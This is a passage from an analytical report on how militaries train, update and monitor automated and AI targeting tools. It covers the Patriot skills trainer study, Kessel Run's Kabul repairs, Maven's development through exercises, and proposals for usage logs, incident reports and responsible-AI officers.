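These practice battles prepared crews for an intense attack, but in 2003 enemy missiles were rare and friendly aircraft were numerous. Although the scenarios included friendly aircraft, crews who mostly practise under heavy attack may come to expect alarms to be real.

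### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues also built a computer course to give inexperienced crews practice at hard decisions. It presents a fictional war as a series of still radar images. At each point the soldier chooses what to do, or ranks several options, and marks the facts behind the choice. The first of its five modules is easy and gives full feedback. The last three are harder, and soldiers often learn they chose badly only when the situation gets worse.

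The program scores each soldier's ranking by its distance from the consensus of a panel of Patriot experts. For each option, it squares the difference between the soldier's rank and the experts' rank, then adds up the results. If the experts rank an option first and the soldier ranks it fourth, that option adds nine points. A total of zero means perfect agreement.

Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg tried the course in a single session, spending a little over two hours on the modules. More than half had been in their current job for six months or less. None was a commissioned officer, so the group did not include the lieutenants who usually decide whether to fire.

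Average scores fell from 76 per cent on the first module to 64 per cent on the second and to between 42 and 53 per cent on the last three. Because the modules became harder and the soldiers did not take tests of equal difficulty before and after the course, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether they learned anything.

The evidence of improvement comes from the soldiers' ratings of their own skill, on a scale from 0 (no experience) to 7 (able to train others). They seem to have given both the before and after ratings once the session was over. The average ratings rose in all 11 areas, and Graves and colleagues report that six of the increases were statistically significant. The table shows four of the 11 areas.

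| Skill | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting work and task priorities | 3.94 | 4.89 | Yes |
| Anticipating what an aircraft intends | 4.44 | 5.22 | Yes |
| Dealing with wrongly classified tracks | 3.72 | 4.33 | No, narrowly |
| Dealing with a coordinated attack on the battery | 3.00 | 3.50 | No |

Wrongly classified tracks were the central problem in 2003, and that increase just missed significance. The six significant increases are also weaker evidence than they appear, because 11 comparisons have a good chance of producing at least one significant result by luck, and none of the six would survive the strictest common correction for this. That correction may be too severe here, since every average rose, but people who have just finished a course often feel that it helped.

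Using experts' agreement as the standard is also a problem because the experts differed among themselves. Some soldiers also disputed the official answers, sometimes because their own battery had different procedures. Before 2003, a panel of Patriot experts might well have agreed that crews should trust the computer. A better test would give 20 soldiers this course and 20 others the usual drills, then show both groups the same unfamiliar tracks, each with a known answer.

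Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show any improvement in real operations. They did show that a course can be realistic without revealing how the secret parts of Patriot work, so soldiers can practise hard decisions on an ordinary laptop.

### Why simulators struggle with rare events

Simulators let crews practise dangerous situations safely, but Hawley argues that the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in are the hardest to train for. Someone has to imagine such a situation before a simulator can present it, and if the crew practises it often enough, it becomes routine.

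Errors are also more frequent in a simulator than in real operations. If a system misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 5,000, a crew would have to watch about 100,000 friendly aircraft to practise on 20 such errors. An instructor will therefore include errors far more often, but the crew will then expect trouble in a way that nobody can on an ordinary night shift. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the shootdowns, described the real job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A 30-minute simulated battle prepares a crew for the panic but not for the hours of boredom before it.

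Instructors could hide simulated tracks among real ones during ordinary shifts. But with a live missile system, someone might mistake the simulation for a real attack, as happened in 1979, when a training tape set off a false nuclear warning.

### Why training cannot repair a bad display

Training also does little to fix a confusing display, even if instructors tell sailors to read every alert. According to *Machine Failing*, the commander of the destroyer McCain got used to running the steering system in backup mode partly because he could not understand some of its automatic functions during sea trials. His crew ignored the system's alerts because the display was crowded and hard to interpret, and the technical documentation was poor.

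The Vincennes's operators could have learned to write down an aircraft's altitude, wait a few seconds and compare it with the new reading. That would have given them another task during a fight, when the computer could have done the subtraction. The engineer who asked for a display of the change in altitude accepts that his managers had some good objections. Screen space was limited, more information might have overloaded the crew, and the width of the radar beam made the rate of climb hard to calculate. Developers can settle such an argument by letting operators try a prototype, which requires the two groups to work together before the design is final.

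### Repairing software during the Kabul evacuation

Kessel Run's repair of its flight-planning software during the 2021 Kabul evacuation shows what such cooperation can achieve. The United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people, at one point using half of the US Air Force's C-17 transport planes, so there were more flights than the software was designed for.

Within 12 hours the team had added computing capacity and changed the display to fit more missions on the screen. One of the engineers quoted in *Machine Failing* said they tried the changes in a separate test area while liaison officers, some of them on the ground, asked users what they needed.

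The users' help probably mattered more for the display than for the computing capacity. Any team with quick access to more servers could have added capacity, but the engineers couldn't redesign the display without knowing what planners needed to see.

Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, said the repair would have been impossible if users had first seen the software in a single final release. He has an interest in saying so, but the programme that Kessel Run replaced gives his claim some support. The Air Force awarded the earlier programme's contract to Lockheed Martin in 2006, and users still had little involvement ten years later, though how that software would have performed in Kabul is unknown.

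A serious scheduling error could have sent a plane out without refuelling support and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers, but planners would usually have had more time to notice the mistake than a missile crew has. *Machine Failing* accepts that frequent releases without fixed requirements may be wrong for systems such as nuclear command and control.

### How an Army corps revised Maven through exercises

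The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, worked with Maven's developers for several years. Probasco's account of this work, *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one of the exercises.

In each 90-day cycle, the corps set a goal and companies built something to meet it, sometimes competing on the same task. Soldiers then tried the result in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, showed them how to use the system and noted what frustrated them. Another contractor, the MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests. Because the contract set goals instead of detailed requirements, the corps could change direction between cycles.

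The Pentagon had first assigned the project to an Army intelligence brigade, but the corps turned it towards artillery. The developers helped to redesign the tool for its new job, whereas developers often learn that a tool has acquired a new purpose only later or not at all.

Soldiers also learned when to stop relying on an algorithm. When they noticed that one algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, developers improved it. Operators switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy drop. This is the most encouraging evidence in Probasco's account, because these users adjusted their trust to how well the tool was working. She does not report how often a drop in accuracy went unnoticed.

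Probasco writes that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. C4ISRNET reports that one pass through the targeting process in the corps's exercises now takes less than a minute.

These figures measure how quickly a small staff can process targets, not how many of the targets were correct or how often the staff caught the software's mistakes. The corps was firing at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The count of 20 people presumably excludes the engineers from at least 21 companies who built and adjusted the software.

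Army leaders hope that firing units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of staff time, including any check by a second person.

Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* adds that exercises without the stress and unpredictability of a real opponent can make a tool look readier for battle than it is.

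General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the project by how efficiently it produced targets, not by development milestones. This gave the developers room to experiment but also led them to improve mainly what he measured. Kurilla later took over Central Command and brought parts of Maven into its work. Before the Minab strike, some of that command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records. Exercises that planted such records and counted how many got through might have corrected that expectation.

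Maven has since spread well beyond the units that helped develop it. DefenseScoop quotes an Army official who says soldiers now use systems such as Maven down to platoon level in some cases. Most of those platoons presumably have no engineer to ask when the software starts to perform badly.

### Can updates outrun testing and training?

*Machine Failing* rejects the belief of some Pentagon project managers that strict requirements and fixed stages make software safer, but training may not keep up with frequent updates. A 90-day cycle can produce four versions a year, so a soldier who spends a year in another job may come back to a tool that has changed four times. The Army spent from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 preparing one unit to test one Patriot upgrade, and Hawley and Mares report that its crews completed the training events without reaching the required standard. The project that produced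 the Patriot skills trainer took 20 months, long enough for six 90-day cycles.

Slow updates can also lead to deaths, as at Dhahran, where the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the Scud struck. Several small changes are usually easier to learn than one large one, and many updates don't affect what an operator sees or does.

It therefore makes sense to treat updates differently according to what they change. A fix to a system's clock can go out as soon as engineers have tested the software. An update that ranks targets differently or removes a confirmation step should first go through a trial with users. Developers won't always recognise which kind of update they have. On the Vincennes, for example, the computer apparently reused the airliner's track number, which its programmers considered routine housekeeping.

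The 18th Airborne Corps partly avoided the problem by tying each cycle to an exercise, so that soldiers practised with a new version while the developers watched. This suits a unit that can hold an exercise every three months. Other units will need fewer updates or more time to train.

### Monitoring after fielding

A force can also track how people use a tool once it is in service. The simplest way is to log what the tool recommended, what the user decided and how long the decision took. If the typical check falls from four minutes to 40 seconds over a few months, a commander could notice the change before anyone strikes the wrong building.

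Such data help only if someone studies them and has the authority to act on them. Israeli recordings that revealed Patriot's clock error reached the Army two weeks before the 1991 Dhahran attack but did not prevent it.

Incident reports can include near misses and complaints that a log would not record. CSET recommends that units document AI systems' flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already do for other mishaps. Such reports will still leave out errors that nobody notices or that people hide for fear of punishment.

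Users also need to be told when the software changes. A useful notice would explain what is different, where the tool may now perform worse and which old checks still apply. The Army's warning to Patriot crews before Dhahran was too vague to act on.

CSET's most concrete proposal is to appoint a responsible-AI officer in each unit, who would pass on new information, teach colleagues about the tools and report incidents to a higher authority. CSET also wants operators involved in lethal operations to pass an exam, and units to renew their certification regularly.

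Britain has partly done this. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 defence organisations, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, have each named a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers submit annual statements backed by evidence, but they do not test systems or oversee their use in operations. A few organisations also have working-level officers like those CSET proposed. The ministry calls them a "model for success" but publishes no figures on the incidents they have reported or prevented. It says the whole effort is at a "formative stage" and that the biggest challenge is a shortage of qualified people. The report does not mention usage logs or update notices.

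The US military services have mishap reporting, and Maven's developers had a contractor for continuous testing. Some tools keep partial logs. Claude Gov, for example, has a monitor that scores each prompt for risk. No public evidence shows that American units routinely have responsible-AI officers, or that anyone tracks how long staff spend checking a target.

Official monitoring can also miss tools that units find for themselves. Perry World House describes "shadow" adoption, in which units adapt commercial or open-source AI without formal acquisition. The supplier of such a tool may not know that it has military users to notify.

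### Which practices have the best evidence?

The table ranks the practices by how well the evidence supports them, with the best-supported first.

| Practice | Best evidence | In place? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers work with users throughout | Repairs in Kabul, Maven's exercises, FalconView | In some US programmes |
| Crews practise on hard, ambiguous cases | Navy research after the Vincennes; repeated errors by Patriot crews trained mainly in drills | Partly, mostly before deployments |
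| Logs and incident reports | Israeli Patriot recorders in 1991 | Mishap reports exist; use of logs is unclear |
| Notice of software changes | Harm from the vague Patriot warning in 1991 | Unclear |
| Responsible-AI officers in units | The UK ministry's view of its own early examples | In a few British organisations |

Work between developers and users comes first because people in several separate projects found a fault and fixed it quickly. These are mostly participants' own success stories, and they are better evidence of quick repairs than of fewer accidents. The evidence for hard practice comes more from what went wrong without it. The West Point experiment does not provide evidence that such practice works, because it did not test any training.

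Ranking these practices by how much they could help might change the order. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide cannot call an engineer, so difficult training may help them more than faster updates. Notices rank low mainly because nobody seems to have studied them, but they cost very little, and a clear one might have prevented the deaths at Dhahran.
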